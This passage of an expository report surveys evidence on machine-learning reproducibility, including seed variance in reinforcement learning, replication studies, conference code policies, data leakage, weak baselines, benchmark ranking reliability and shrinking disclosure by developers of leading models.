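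No paper got a yes on all 16 questions, and the average score was 24%. *On Reproducible AI*, by Gundersen, Gil and Aha, reports that 8% of the papers came with the code for their method, about a third with the test data, and 4% with the program's output. Around half came with at least some data (49% in the original survey, 56% in Gundersen's later column). The average score rose from 21% in 2013 and 2014 to 27% in 2016, a small but statistically significant improvement.

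Gundersen and Kjensmo concluded that most of the results were irreproducible without trying to reproduce any of them. They also scored strictly. A paper got credit for stating its problem only if it explicitly called it a problem, so it could lose points for its style. The strict scoring doesn't affect the figure for code, because releasing code isn't a matter of wording. But the 24% measures reporting, and is little guide to how many results would fail to reproduce.

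Authors had little reason to report more. Gundersen, Gil and Aha point out that documentation takes authors time and mostly benefits outsiders who want to check the work. Authors can even gain by reporting less, because anyone who confirms a method from a sparse description has to replicate it, which supports the method more strongly than rerunning the original experiment.

### One algorithm that looked like two

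The best-known demonstration that training results are fragile comes from reinforcement learning, in which a program acts in an environment, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its policy (its rule for choosing actions) to collect more. In deep reinforcement learning, the policy is a neural network. *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (Henderson, Islam and colleagues, 2017) tested four popular algorithms, TRPO, PPO, DDPG and ACKTR, on simulated robots that learn to move, including the two-legged HalfCheetah and the one-legged Hopper. The team usually trained each algorithm with five random seeds and changed one thing at a time.

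They began with hyperparameters, the settings a researcher picks before training, such as network size. With two layers of 64 units, PPO scored 2,201 on HalfCheetah and 2,790 on Hopper. With layers of 400 and 300 units, it scored −1,180 and 61. PPO is designed to keep each update to the policy small, but with the larger network the average update was about 33 times as large by a standard measure, so other settings would have needed adjusting too. The same larger network raised DDPG's score on HalfCheetah from 4,198 to 5,579. Giving both algorithms the same network would therefore favour one or the other, depending on its size.

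The choice of code mattered as much. Henderson and colleagues ran three public implementations of TRPO with the same hyperparameters. On HalfCheetah, the original code scored 1,939, a second version 834, and OpenAI's 205. On Hopper, OpenAI's version did best of the three. A new method compared against TRPO could therefore look very good or quite ordinary depending on which version the researchers downloaded, even if they acted honestly and didn't know that the versions differed.

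The algorithms' rankings also changed with the task. DDPG ranked first of the four on HalfCheetah and last on Hopper, so a paper that showed only HalfCheetah would mislead its readers. In a third task, called Swimmer, a simulated creature could earn a reward of about 130 by curling up and flailing. Its score would rise during training as if it were learning to swim, and readers would need a video to see that it wasn't.

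In their last test, Henderson and colleagues trained TRPO ten times on HalfCheetah, changing only the random seed. They split the runs into two groups of five and plotted each group's average score during training. The two curves looked like they came from different algorithms, and the difference was statistically significant (p = 0.0016). Every reinforcement-learning paper they had reviewed used five seeds or fewer.

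There are 126 ways to split ten runs into two groups of five, though, and some of those splits are bound to look striking. The experiment proves that five seeds can mislead, but it doesn't measure how often they do.

### How many seeds a comparison needs

Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018), in *How Many Random Seeds?*, estimated how often statistical tests find a difference between two groups of runs of the same algorithm. They first ran DDPG under two names, with five seeds each, and got a "significant" difference (p = 0.031). Then they took 42 runs of one algorithm, repeatedly drew two groups from them at random, and tested each pair for a difference. With five seeds per group, Welch's t-test, a standard way to compare two averages, gave a false alarm slightly more often than the intended 5% of the time. The bootstrap, another common method, did so about 10% of the time.

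At these rates, a researcher who reports every run and applies the t-test will seldom find a difference between two identical algorithms, even with five seeds. The greater danger is missing a real improvement. Colas and colleagues compared two variants of DDPG that differ in how they add random exploration. In five runs each, the averages were 3,523 and 4,905, but the scores varied so much that the t-test found no significant difference. They calculated that the test had a 51% chance of missing a true difference of that size with five seeds, and a 19% chance with ten. When they ran ten seeds, the test found a significant difference (p = 0.0037).

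The number of seeds needed therefore depends on the size of the difference relative to the variation between runs, and a small pilot study tends to underestimate that variation. In one of their examples, a researcher with an unlucky five-run pilot would plan for seven seeds when the comparison needs 17. They recommend running a pilot of at least 20 runs, then using more seeds than the calculation gives. Few academic groups can afford that when each run takes days on expensive hardware.

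More seeds help only if the author reports them all. Henderson and colleagues observed that researchers not uncommonly trained several times and reported only the best runs. To see what this does, suppose that the scores of one algorithm follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. A single run scores below μ + zσ with probability Φ(z), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, so all ten runs do so with probability Φ(z)¹⁰. Writing φ for the normal density, the best of the ten will on average lie above the mean by

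σ ∫ 10 z φ(z) Φ(z)⁹ dz ≈ 1.54σ.

If a researcher reports the best of ten runs of a supposedly new method and the average run of an identical baseline, the new method will appear better by about 1.5 standard deviations. With the best of 100 runs, the gap grows to 2.5, so a laboratory with more computing power can report a larger false improvement. Reporting the average of the best five of ten runs inflates the result less, but still by about 0.74 standard deviations.

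These are large effects in practice. In the ten-seed comparison, the weaker DDPG variant averaged 3,690 with a standard deviation of 1,086. The best of ten such runs would be expected to score about 5,360, which is slightly more than the 5,323 that the better variant averaged. Picking the best run would have hidden a real improvement, or created an imaginary one of 45%. (The scores were not quite normally distributed, so these figures are approximate.)

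A company that trains ten models and deploys the best one can fairly report that model's results. But to claim that its training method is better than a baseline, the company needs to give the baseline ten attempts too.

### 255 papers and one programmer

In *A Step Toward Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning Research*, Raff (2019) tried to write working versions of algorithms from 255 papers, dated 1984 to 2017, without looking at the authors' code. Raff counted an attempt as a success if the new program confirmed at least 75% of the paper's claims, with some latitude. For example, if a paper claimed its method was 700 times faster, 300 times faster was close enough. By this standard, 162 papers (63.5%) replicated.

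Raff then checked 26 features of each paper to see which were associated with successful replication. Ten were, where chance alone would produce about one. Papers were replicated more often if they specified their hyperparameters, used more tables and had fewer equations per page. Papers with formal proofs but little practical detail did worse than experimental ones. Papers with detailed pseudocode (an outline of the algorithm in half-formal language) did better than those with a terse list of steps, but so did papers with no pseudocode. Raff never replicated a paper that needed a cluster of computers, despite having access to one.

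The strongest predictor was readability, which Raff measured by how many times he had to read the paper before the program seemed complete. He replicated every paper that took a single reading. The measure is partly circular, since someone stuck on an algorithm will reread a paper more, however well it is written.

Releasing code made no significant difference to whether a paper could be reproduced. Raff deliberately ignored the code, so this shows only that people who release code don't write clearer papers, and it isn't a case against releasing code. The year of publication didn't matter either, so if machine learning had a crisis, it had probably been going on for decades.

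For 50 papers, Raff also wrote to the authors. He replicated 22 of the 26 papers whose authors replied, but only one of the 24 whose authors did not. Later papers often compare the wrong groups when they say that authors' help raised the success rate from 63.5% to about 85%. The 50 papers were harder to replicate than the rest. Raff succeeded with 23 of them (46%), compared with 139 of the other 205 (68%). Authors who knew that their results were sound may also have been more likely to reply. Even so, the gap between 22 of 26 and one of 24 is very large, and suggests that many papers left out information that their authors could supply by email.

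Raff's own impressions support this. Raff had not recorded why each attempt failed, but remembered ambiguous notation, missing steps and unstated settings, and rarely suspected that a result was false. One algorithm took four and a half years of intermittent work to replicate, and would have counted as a failure under a deadline. Irreproducible research therefore does not necessarily mislead people about AI, because a result that outsiders cannot obtain may still be correct. The 36.5% failure rate is closer to an upper limit on the share of wrong results than to an estimate of it.

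The sample limits how far these results generalize. Raff did all the work alone and chose the papers, many of them for a software library he was writing. Some described famous algorithms that textbooks and lecture notes also explain, which would make them easier to reproduce than a typical paper. But a specialist in each topic might have succeeded where Raff failed.

### What NeurIPS changed in 2019

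NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, responded in 2019 with a code policy, a checklist and a reproducibility challenge. *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (Pineau, Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues, 2020) describes how each worked. Under the code policy, NeurIPS expected code for accepted papers with new algorithms by the final deadline, but did not require it.

Some researchers objected that their data were confidential or that their employer owned the software, and others that nobody else could afford to repeat the largest experiments. The organizers answered that authors with confidential data could add results on a public dataset, and that other teams had reproduced even AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go-playing program, within months. A subtler objection was that rerunning faulty code reproduces the fault. That is true, and it is why results should also be replicated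 with new code, but publishing the original code makes the fault much easier to find.

The share of accepted papers with code rose from under 50% in 2018 to 74.4% in 2019. The policy's effect is hard to isolate because code sharing was already becoming more common, and ICML, another large conference, reached 67% the same year with what its organizers called encouragement. A link also doesn't guarantee that the code is useful. About 40% of authors said they had provided code when they first submitted, and reviewers confirmed this for 71.5% of those papers. Reviewers noted in 5,298 reviews that code was available. They looked at it in 2,255 cases and found it helpful in 1,315.

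All authors had to state on a checklist whether they had described their data, hyperparameters, number of runs and so on. They could answer "no" or "not applicable" without penalty. For 36% of submissions, the authors answered that error bars did not apply. Some of these papers were purely theoretical, but only 9% of submissions gave theory as their main subject. Many of the others must have reported a measurement without indicating how much it might vary, two years after Henderson and colleagues showed why this matters. About a third of reviewers said the checklist helped them judge a paper.

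In the challenge, volunteers from 73 institutions, often students on a machine-learning course, signed up to check 173 accepted papers. They published their reports online, and NeurIPS reviewers chose a small number for the journal *ReScience*. Pineau and colleagues do not give a success rate because most reports were too nuanced for one. In his column, Gundersen reports that 30% of the 98 participants in an earlier challenge, at the 2018 ICLR conference, came away more convinced that the field had a reproducibility crisis, and 8% came away less convinced.

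Pineau and colleagues acknowledge that they have no conclusive evidence that the programme made papers better. The programme changed what authors disclosed, or at least coincided with the change. Determining whether it also led more results to replicate would require comparing replication rates before and after.

### Thirty highly cited papers

The figures that advocates of open code now quote most come from *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Open Science in AI* (Gundersen, Cappelen and colleagues, 2024). The team picked the ten most cited experimental AI papers from each of 2012, 2014 and 2016, then rejected eight of the 30 because it could not get the data or hardware needed to check them. One of the eight was the AlphaGo paper, which a team with better access to data or hardware might have been able to check. Of the remaining 22 papers, seven had published both code and data, and 15 only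 data. The team spent up to 40 hours on each paper and did not contact its authors.

| What the original authors shared | Papers | Fully reproduced | Partly reproduced | Failed | No result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code and data | 7 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Data only | 15 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 5 |

Counting full and partial successes together, they reproduced 86% of the papers with code and data and 33% of those with data alone.

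The team counted a paper as fully reproduced if every experiment they finished matched the original, no matter how many they left unfinished. They did not finish all the experiments for any of the seven papers with code. They counted one paper as a success after finishing only one of its ten experiments, which matched. A paper counted as partly reproduced if at least one experiment matched and others did not. The criteria for failure were just as loose. Five of the ten unsuccessful papers with data only remain untested, because the team ran out of time or found the description too vague to get a result.

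The two percentages also measure different things. The team mostly reran the original code when they had it, but when they had only the data they had to write the program themselves, which is a form of replication and much harder to do in 40 hours. Raff, working alone but without a deadline and with years of practice, succeeded almost twice as often at a similar task. So the gap between 86% and 33% is good evidence that code saves outsiders a great deal of work, but not that papers with code are more often right.

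With so few papers, chance could also explain some of the gap. The 95% confidence interval is about 42% to nearly 100% for six successes out of seven, and about 12% to 62% for five out of 15. Fisher's exact test, which suits small samples, gives a p-value of about 0.06 for the difference. Other attempts with code and data have had less success. *CORE-Bench* (2024) reviewed the 2022 round of the reproducibility challenge and found that 18 of 28 papers with full code and data reproduced completely (64%). Gundersen and colleagues cite a study of eight language-processing papers in which only 25% reproduced completely. If the true rate is within the range of these results, outsiders still cannot fully confirm a substantial share of papers that provide all their code and data.

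The team also concluded that documenting data matters more than documenting code. For five papers, the dataset the team found online did not match the one the authors described, and for four, the authors did not explain how they had divided the data for training and testing. The team could not reproduce any of these papers. Messy or incomplete code seldom prevented reproduction. But the team could find messy code only where code had been released, and it reproduced six of the seven papers with code, so code problems were bound to look harmless in this sample. The finding about data is more convincing, because a program trained or tested on the wrong data can't be expected to give the right numbers.

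### What conferences ask for now

Conferences have been slow to go beyond their 2019 approach. Gundersen and colleagues reviewed the checklists of NeurIPS 2023, AAAI 2024 and IJCAI 2024, and found that all three conferences asked for code and data but did not require authors to share them. They suggest that authors who withhold either should have to explain why, and that editors could reject a paper if the reasons are poor. Protecting patients' privacy would often be a good reason, but editors would have to decide whether a company's commercial interest is one too.

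Sharing code and data still appears to be largely voluntary in 2026. *Position* (2026), published in September, proposes ways to make results easier to verify "if we can't enforce reproducibility", in the words of its full title, and names unreleased code and data as the more prominent obstacle. It also describes what the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* has added: a checklist, structured abstracts, badges for papers with open materials, and a place to publish reports of attempts to reproduce its papers. Publishing these reports gives researchers some credit for checking results, which conferences have mostly left to volunteers and students.

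All these measures depend on researchers having the materials to share. Gundersen and colleagues warn that researchers increasingly experiment on language models whose developers have released neither the code nor the training data. Even if these researchers publish all their own code, outsiders may still be unable to find out why a model behaved as it did.

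## 2018 to 2026: did unreliable results slow research?

A paper that nobody can reproduce wastes its readers' time, but it slows a field only if other researchers build on it or compare their work with it. Lipton and Steinhardt, in *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship*, warned that flawed machine-learning papers could slow later research in this way. The most direct evidence comes from teams that tuned old and new methods from several years of papers equally carefully, then tested whether the new ones were better.

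### Gains that shrank under equal tuning

Recommender systems choose which films or products to show each user. In *Are We Really Making Much Progress?*, Ferrari Dacrema, Cremonesi and Jannach (2019) collected 18 conference papers from 2015 to 2018 that proposed neural networks for this task, and reproduced the results of seven. They then properly tuned much simpler methods, such as recommending whatever people with similar tastes had liked, and compared the seven networks with them. Six of the networks often performed worse than the simple methods. The seventh performed better than them, but did not consistently beat a linear model from 2011.

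Some networks did worse than simply recommending the most popular items to everyone. On data from the review site Epinions, one network's five suggestions included the right item 42% of the time, while the five most popular items included it 54% of the time. The original paper had not tried that comparison. Another network had appeared to find 50% more of the relevant films than any simple method, but only on the test data its authors had shared, in which the popularity of many films was very different from what random selection would give. On randomly selected test data, which is what the paper had described, the network did slightly worse than recommending the most popular films.

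The team later widened its search to 26 papers in *A Troubling Analysis of Reproducibility and Progress in Recommender Systems Research* (Ferrari Dacrema, Boglio and colleagues, 2019). It could test the methods from 12 of them, and simpler methods outperformed 11. The team calls this "phantom progress" and describes how it spreads through weak baselines. For example, a neural method from 2017 became a standard baseline, although older methods could beat it on both of the datasets the team tried. A newer network that beats this baseline looks like an advance but may still be worse than methods from before 2017. The team retuned the old methods but kept the published settings for nearly all the new ones, which could have favoured the old ones. But the original authors had chosen those settings for the same data, so this probably explains little of the result.

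*A Metric Learning Reality Check* (Musgrave, Belongie and Lim, 2020) found much the same in metric learning, which trains a network to place similar images close together so that people can search by picture. Papers in this area usually propose a new loss function, the formula that measures a network's errors during training. Many claimed to more than double the accuracy of the 2006 contrastive loss. Musgrave and colleagues trained the same network with 14 methods from 2006 to 2019, gave each method the same amount of tuning, and averaged ten runs. The table shows the share of images whose nearest neighbour was of the same kind when four trained networks were used together.

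| Images | Contrastive loss (2006) | Best newer method |
|---|---|---|
| Birds | 68.1% | 67.7% |
| Cars | 81.8% | 85.5% |
| Online products | 73.1% | 76.2% |

The much larger gains reported in the papers came mostly from unequal comparisons. One widely cited 2017 paper used a better network than the methods it was compared with. Before any training on the bird pictures, that network scored 48.7% on them, against 41.1% for the network the other methods used. Most papers also used the test data to choose their best settings. Some of the low scores for the old methods seem to come from a 2016 paper that ran them with poor settings, and later papers kept citing those scores instead of rerunning the methods.

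Picture search improved, but partly for reasons that had little to do with the formulas the papers were about. People who only wanted a working search tool still benefited, but the papers badly misled researchers deciding which formula to develop further. Comparing methods under a common setup can also be unfair. FastAP, one of the newer methods, did much better when Musgrave and colleagues trained it on larger batches of images.

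*Running Fast Standing Still*, a newsletter article, lists similar findings for shrinking neural networks, searching documents, generating images and modelling language. In language modelling, a design from 1997 beat newer ones once researchers adjusted its settings.

The pattern returned in 2025, in research on training language models to reason. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) retested small open models on mathematics exams. One exam, AIME 2024, has 30 questions, so a single answer changes the score by 3.3 points. On the smaller exams, scores varied widely with the random seed. The same model's score also differed by up to 8 points between computer clusters, and models scored lower without the prompt format they had been trained on.

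Several groups had used reinforcement learning to try to improve a small model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. Hochlehnert and colleagues retested nine modified versions and found robust gains across exams in only one, DeepScaleR. The unmodified model averaged 28.7% on AIME 2024 over ten seeds, with a standard deviation of 4.8 points. If the scores are roughly normal, two single runs of that model would differ by more than 10 points about one time in seven. One group, OpenRS, had reported gains of 10% to 15% on several exams, but in the retest its three versions averaged 28.9%, 31.3% and 29.7%, which is no clear improvement.

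Counting a version called STILL-3 among the failures may have been a little strict. It averaged 34.7% on AIME 2024, a lead of 6 points, and a t-test on the published averages gives p ≈ 0.02. But the lead shrank to under 2 points on the 2025 exam, which suggests that much of it was specific to the older questions.

Gains from other training methods carried over to the new exam. With supervised fine-tuning, which here means training a small model on worked solutions from a larger one, OpenThinker scored 26.0%, compared with 7.3% for the model it started from. Reinforcement learning also clearly helped models that had not already learned from a larger one. A group choosing its next project from the published scores could not have known which gains would last. But the retest came out in April 2025, only three months after DeepSeek's release, whereas the weak baselines in metric learning had misled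 people for about four years.

### Leakage in the sciences that adopted machine learning

Many scientists outside computer science now use machine learning to predict diseases, wars or the behaviour of molecules, and treat accurate predictions as evidence for a scientific claim. In *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2023) reviewed how such studies go wrong and sorted the leakage they found into eight types.

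| Type of leakage | What goes wrong |
|---|---|
| No test set | Researchers test the model on the data they trained it on. |
| Joint preparation | They fill gaps or rebalance the data before setting the test data aside. |
| Joint choice of variables | They pick the predictors that work best on all the data, including the test data. |
| Duplicates | The same record is in both the training and the test data. |
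| Illegitimate variables | A predictor gives the answer away, such as the use of blood-pressure drugs in a model that predicts high blood pressure. |
| Temporal leakage | The model trains on later data than it is tested on, so it learns from the future. |
| Dependence | Training and test data contain related records, such as different images of one patient. |
| Biased test sample | The test leaves out hard cases, such as borderline cases in a study of autism diagnosis. |

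Kapoor and Narayanan define leakage broadly enough to include a biased test sample. Earlier writers did not count this as leakage, and it passes no information from the test data to the model. Kapoor and Narayanan include it because, like other leakage, it makes the measured accuracy higher than the model would achieve in the situation the scientific claim is about.

Their 2023 paper counted 294 affected papers in 17 fields. Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, a running list last updated in May 2024, has 648 papers in 30 fields, drawn from 41 reviews by them and other researchers. The 20 reviews that state how many papers they examined found errors in a total of 560 out of 1,014 papers, or 55%. One review of legal research accounts for 156 of the 560, and without it the share is 48%.

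People tend to review fields where they expect trouble, so these figures are not an estimate for all of science. The figures also don't measure how much of each result came from leakage, which could be a little or nearly all of it. However, most of the reviewers read only the papers and not the code, so they would have missed any leakage that the text did not reveal.

Kapoor and Narayanan's most detailed case was civil-war prediction, the earlier example of results that are repeatable but not valid. They searched 124 papers and kept the 12 that focused on predicting civil war, used separate test data, and shared complete code and data. Of the 12, only the four flawed studies described earlier claimed an advantage for complex models, such as random forests (which combine many decision trees). Kapoor and Narayanan found no errors in the other eight.

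One team had filled in missing values for the training and test data together. Two others had wrongly reused a dataset with values filled in. The fourth used predictors that were proxies for the outcome. When researchers estimate a missing value from all the records, the estimate can contain information from the test data. Complex models pick up this information more easily than simple ones, so the leakage favoured the complex models.

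These studies measured accuracy by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a model gives a higher risk score to a randomly chosen outbreak of war than to a randomly chosen case of peace. Random guessing scores 0.5. After correction, the complex models kept a lead in only one study, where it fell from 0.14 to 0.01. Another of the 12 papers had no leakage, but its test data included only 11 outbreaks of war. Its reported AUC of 0.85 has a 95% confidence interval from 0.66 to 0.95, which is too wide to rank its model against the others.

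A comparison can also be unfair without any leakage. Physicists and engineers use partial differential equations to describe how fluids move, and computers can take a long time to solve them. In *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, McGreivy and Hakim (2024) examined 76 papers claiming that machine learning outperformed a standard method on such equations, and found that 60 (79%) used a weak baseline. For example, a learned solver that gives a rough answer will look very fast beside a conventional one set to be far more precise than necessary. McGreivy and Hakim also found signs that negative results often go unreported, so an engineer reading this literature would have trouble learning where machine learning does not help.

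### When honest work cannot beat the record

Inflated results can keep valid ones from being published. Suppose the best sound method in a field is 75% accurate, but leakage has given a published method a score of 85%. A researcher who improves the sound method to 78% has made real progress, but reviewers will see a result seven points below the record. The researcher can give up or keep adjusting the model until its score rises, most likely because of another leak.

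Kapoor and Narayanan's essay *Scientists should use AI as a tool, not an oracle* reports that frustrated researchers have written to them privately about this problem. It also describes a feedback loop in which people who expect too much of AI treat a poor score as their own mistake and change the model, but accept a high score without looking for leakage. Their inflated result then raises the next team's expectations.

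If this is common, it is probably the most serious way irreproducible results slow research, because it discourages people who do careful work. But the only evidence is private letters, and nobody has counted the papers that were never published.

There is better evidence that errors last. The essay cites a finding that after a paper failed to replicate, only 3% of the articles citing it also cited the failed replication. *Introducing the REFORMS checklist for ML-based science* mentions a 2020 *Nature* paper on cancer that was cited more than 600 times before anyone discovered its leakage. But errors can also be found quickly. In December 2023, two *Nature* papers reported that AI had found 2.2 million new materials and that a robotic laboratory had made 41. Other scientists soon showed that most of the 41 were misidentified and the rest were already known. An ordinary result in a small field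 may go unchecked for years because it attracts less scrutiny than a spectacular claim.

### The dispute over Google's breast-cancer system

In January 2020, Google researchers reported in *Nature* that an AI system had outperformed radiologists at reading mammograms, the X-rays used to screen for breast cancer. That October, Benjamin Haibe-Kains and some 30 other researchers objected in the same journal that the paper lacked the code and training details others would need to check it. The group included Ioannidis and Joelle Pineau, who had led the reproducibility programme at NeurIPS.

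Google's team replied that patient privacy and its data licences limited what it could share. It published an addendum that described the training in more detail. Researchers could apply for access to the British mammograms, but the American ones stayed private. The team also withheld the code, which it said depended too heavily on Google's internal software to be released.

The reply was reasonable about the images, but privacy and licensing did not explain why the original paper had left out training details. The addendum showed that Google could supply more of them. After it appeared, a well-equipped team could try to build a similar system and test it on other mammograms, but nobody outside Google could rerun the original study. The formal process for getting the British data was at least better than a promise to share data on request. *Scientists should use AI as a tool, not an oracle*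 cites a survey of 1,800 papers whose authors had made that promise, and 93% of them did not share their data.

Nobody in this dispute showed that the result was wrong. Withholding the code still hindered research, because other teams had to rebuild the system before they could improve it or look for its weaknesses. A hospital, however, could learn whether the system worked on its own patients without seeing any code, if Google let it run the test.

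### Why AI advanced quickly anyway

AI advanced very fast while these problems persisted. By 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was helping to solve long-standing problems in mathematics, as noted earlier, and weak baselines cannot explain that kind of progress. Anyone who claims that unreliable papers stall research has to account for it.

The statistician David Donoho's explanation is that the fastest-moving parts of AI share their data and code and compete in open contests with a common score. Anyone can then download the leading program, change one thing and find out the same day whether the score goes up. A false claim does little harm under these conditions, because the next person who tries to build on it finds that it doesn't work.

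In CASP, a contest held every two years, researchers predict the shapes of proteins, and the organisers compare the predictions with newly measured shapes the contestants have not seen. *Benchmarking* (Allueva y Álava, 2026), an interview with the biologist Julio Saez-Rodriguez, credits CASP with spurring the advances behind AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's protein-prediction system. Research on single cells is less settled. The first large AI models for predicting how a cell responds to a genetic change did no better than linear models on one common measure, but other researchers say the large models do better on different measures.

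Donoho's argument supports reproducibility, so it does not really contradict concerns about its absence. It suggests that errors slow research much less where results are easy to check. Kapoor and Narayanan recommend shared contests for the same reason. But shared data alone is not enough. The metric learning papers all used the same few image collections, and their comparisons were still unfair because each team could choose its own network and tune on the test data. A contest works better when someone outside the competing teams sets the rules and withholds the test answers.

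Donoho's conditions may not be necessary for fast progress, either. The leading language models of 2026 are mostly closed but still improve quickly, perhaps because researchers inside a large company can easily rerun one another's work.

### Why rankings can hold when scores do not

Even in open contests, researchers can end up choosing models that do well only on the test data. ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, drove progress in image recognition for most of the 2010s. Researchers tested thousands of ideas on the same test pictures, so they might gradually have selected models that were no better at recognizing other pictures.

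In 2019, Benjamin Recht and colleagues tested whether years of competition on ImageNet had mainly rewarded fitting its test set. They built a new test set, following the original procedure as closely as they could. If it had, the models with the highest scores should have fallen furthest on the new pictures and lost their places. Every model scored lower, but their order stayed largely the same. The published accuracies were therefore too optimistic as a guide to new pictures, but they correctly showed that newer models were better than older ones, which was the conclusion that mattered to most researchers.

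The computer scientist Moritz Hardt has built a general account on results like this. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) quotes him describing benchmarks as "the mistake that made machine learning". Machine-learning researchers put their test data on the internet, although statisticians advise keeping such data locked away. In *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, an essay for his institute, the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, Hardt argues that this worked because rankings carry over from one dataset to another even when scores do not. Researchers tested the idea with ImageNot, a collection of noisy web pictures that they made as different from ImageNet as possible except in size. They trained the main model designs of the ImageNet era on it from scratch, and the designs ranked in the same order as on ImageNet.

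A little algebra shows when this should happen. Suppose that model i has true ability aᵢ, and that its score is

sᵢ = aᵢ + b + eᵢ,

where b is an error common to all models, such as unusually easy questions, and eᵢ is an error specific to model i. Subtracting the score of another model, j, gives

sᵢ − sⱼ = (aᵢ − aⱼ) + (eᵢ − eⱼ).

The common error b cancels, however large it is, so the ranking is right unless the difference between the specific errors is large enough to reverse the difference in ability.

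ImageNet models were trained on the same images and scored on the same test set, so most of the error was common to all of them. In the studies that failed, much of the error affected some methods more than others. A team that carefully tunes its own method but neglects the baseline raises only its own score, and leakage in the civil-war data helped complex models more than simple ones. This is why the same field could produce reliable rankings of image classifiers and misleading rankings of recommender systems in the same decade.

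Hardt thinks that specific errors have grown with language models. Developers train these models on different, mostly undisclosed text, so one model may have seen far more material resembling the test than another. A weaker model can then rank higher because its training happened to prepare it better. Hardt proposes training every model on the same practice material before testing it. This evens out the preparation, but outsiders may lack the necessary access to the models.

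Combining many tests into one ranking causes another problem. Hardt reports that adding weak models to popular combined benchmarks can change the order of the leaders. The mathematics resembles that of elections, in which adding a candidate with no chance of winning can change who wins.

Evidence from late 2026 supports his concern. Hu (2026) found in *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks* that neighbouring systems in the top ten on SWE-bench Verified differ by less than the errors in the benchmark's tests. The top ten may still be better than the systems far below them, but their exact order means little. Liu (2026), in *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards*, examined a public ranking in which a general-purpose agent trailed a specialized one by 13 points on airline customer-service tasks. The general agent often ended conversations in a way that didn't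 trigger the grading program, so about half of its attempts counted as failures without being graded, and grading them closed the gap.

Liu found this error and three others using only published records. Three of the four concerned one of the two rankings, and its maintainers confirmed them within five weeks. Openness did not prevent the mistakes, but it made them quick to find, much as Donoho would predict.

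A benchmark may also rank models correctly without measuring the ability it is meant to measure. In *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, Raji, Bender and colleagues (2022) argue that researchers treated tests such as ImageNet as measures of general visual ability, which no finite set of pictures can represent. This objection weakens the claim that ImageNet scores measured progress towards general intelligence. It weakens Hardt's narrower claim less, because models that did better on ImageNet also did better on many other image collections.

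### How much time was lost

AI advanced rapidly overall, but it might have advanced faster without unreliable papers, and there is no way to test this. A few large advances can account for most of a field's progress while most of its papers add little. In language modelling, the LSTM, a design from 1997, had performed about as well as many supposed improvements before the transformer replaced it and made today's language models possible. The papers proposing those improvements did not prevent this advance, but the researchers who wrote them might have used their time better.

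The evidence suggests that unreliable results slowed research in some fields. In recommender systems, metric learning and several applied sciences, researchers spent years on differences between methods that were much smaller than they believed or did not exist. Mainstream AI research suffered less, because people kept building on its leading methods and soon noticed when one failed. Errors can go unnoticed for a long time in work that nobody reuses, such as a model of civil war that is published in a journal but never used to make a real forecast.

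Accurate results can slow research too. Quanta Magazine describes a 1987 speech benchmark, run by the US military research agency DARPA, on which the AI of the time did no better than simple statistical methods. The result helped dry up interest and funding for about 25 years, until a neural network won the ImageNet contest in 2012. Exaggerated results may therefore have preserved some AI funding that accurate ones would have ended. This doesn't justify exaggeration, but it makes the net effect on the speed of research harder to calculate.

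The growing number of papers makes it harder for checking to keep up. Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues complained in 2019 that the constant flow of papers made it hard to know which baseline was best. In October 2026 arXiv, a server where researchers post papers before peer review, limited each submitter to two papers a month and called the limit a stopgap in response to AI. According to its announcement, *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, monthly submissions had roughly doubled in two years, to 40,363 in September. Times Higher Education reported that they rose again in October, to 42,152, despite the limit. These figures include physics, mathematics and other fields, but they are still far larger than the 173 papers in total that volunteers signed up to check in the 2019 NeurIPS challenge.

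AI might also reduce the work of checking results. CORE-Bench, mentioned earlier for its count of papers that reproduced completely, tests whether AI agents can rerun published code. Rerunning code would catch missing files and wrong numbers, but it would not have caught the leakage in the civil-war studies, which Kapoor and Narayanan found by asking where each piece of data had come from.

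## 2019 to 2026: developers of leading models disclose less

Rerunning a published result requires the code and the model behind it, and the developers of the leading language models now publish much less of both. In 2018, Google released BERT and OpenAI released its first GPT, each with a paper, code and weights (the numbers that training adjusts), so anyone with a suitable computer could run the models, test them again or train them further.

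### GPT-2 and GPT-4

OpenAI first held back a model, GPT-2, in February 2019. The model had 1.5 billion weights, and OpenAI had trained it on text from about eight million web pages. The company published a paper describing the design and test results but released only a much smaller version, because it feared that people would use the full model for fake news, spam and impersonation. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, when it reported no strong evidence of misuse so far. OpenAI kept most of the training data private.

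Critics thought that OpenAI had exaggerated the danger and that the delay mainly hindered researchers. That August, two graduate students at Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, trained a model of the same size on similar data, using about $50,000 of computing. So withholding the weights gave little protection once the paper was out. It also did little harm to reproducibility, because the paper contained enough detail for a replication and OpenAI released the original model within nine months.

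OpenAI's paper on GPT-3 (2020) still gave the model's size, its mix of training data and the computing power used to train it. It also reported how much of the test material had appeared in the training data, but OpenAI did not release the model itself.

The GPT-4 report of March 2023 withheld much more. It ran to about 100 pages and announced high scores on professional exams, but gave no details of the model's architecture, size, hardware, training compute, training data or training method. OpenAI cited competition and safety as its reasons. The report disclosed more about the tests, explaining how OpenAI ran the exams and printing some of the prompts. An outsider with paid access can rerun a test without knowing the architecture, but needs the training details to work out why the model did well.

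Other developers have also become less open. In 2023, Stanford HAI's *Introducing The Foundation Model Transparency Index* ranked Meta's Llama 2 the most transparent of ten models. According to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025), Meta published no technical report for Llama 4, and Google was so late with its documents for Gemini 2.5 that British lawmakers questioned the delay.

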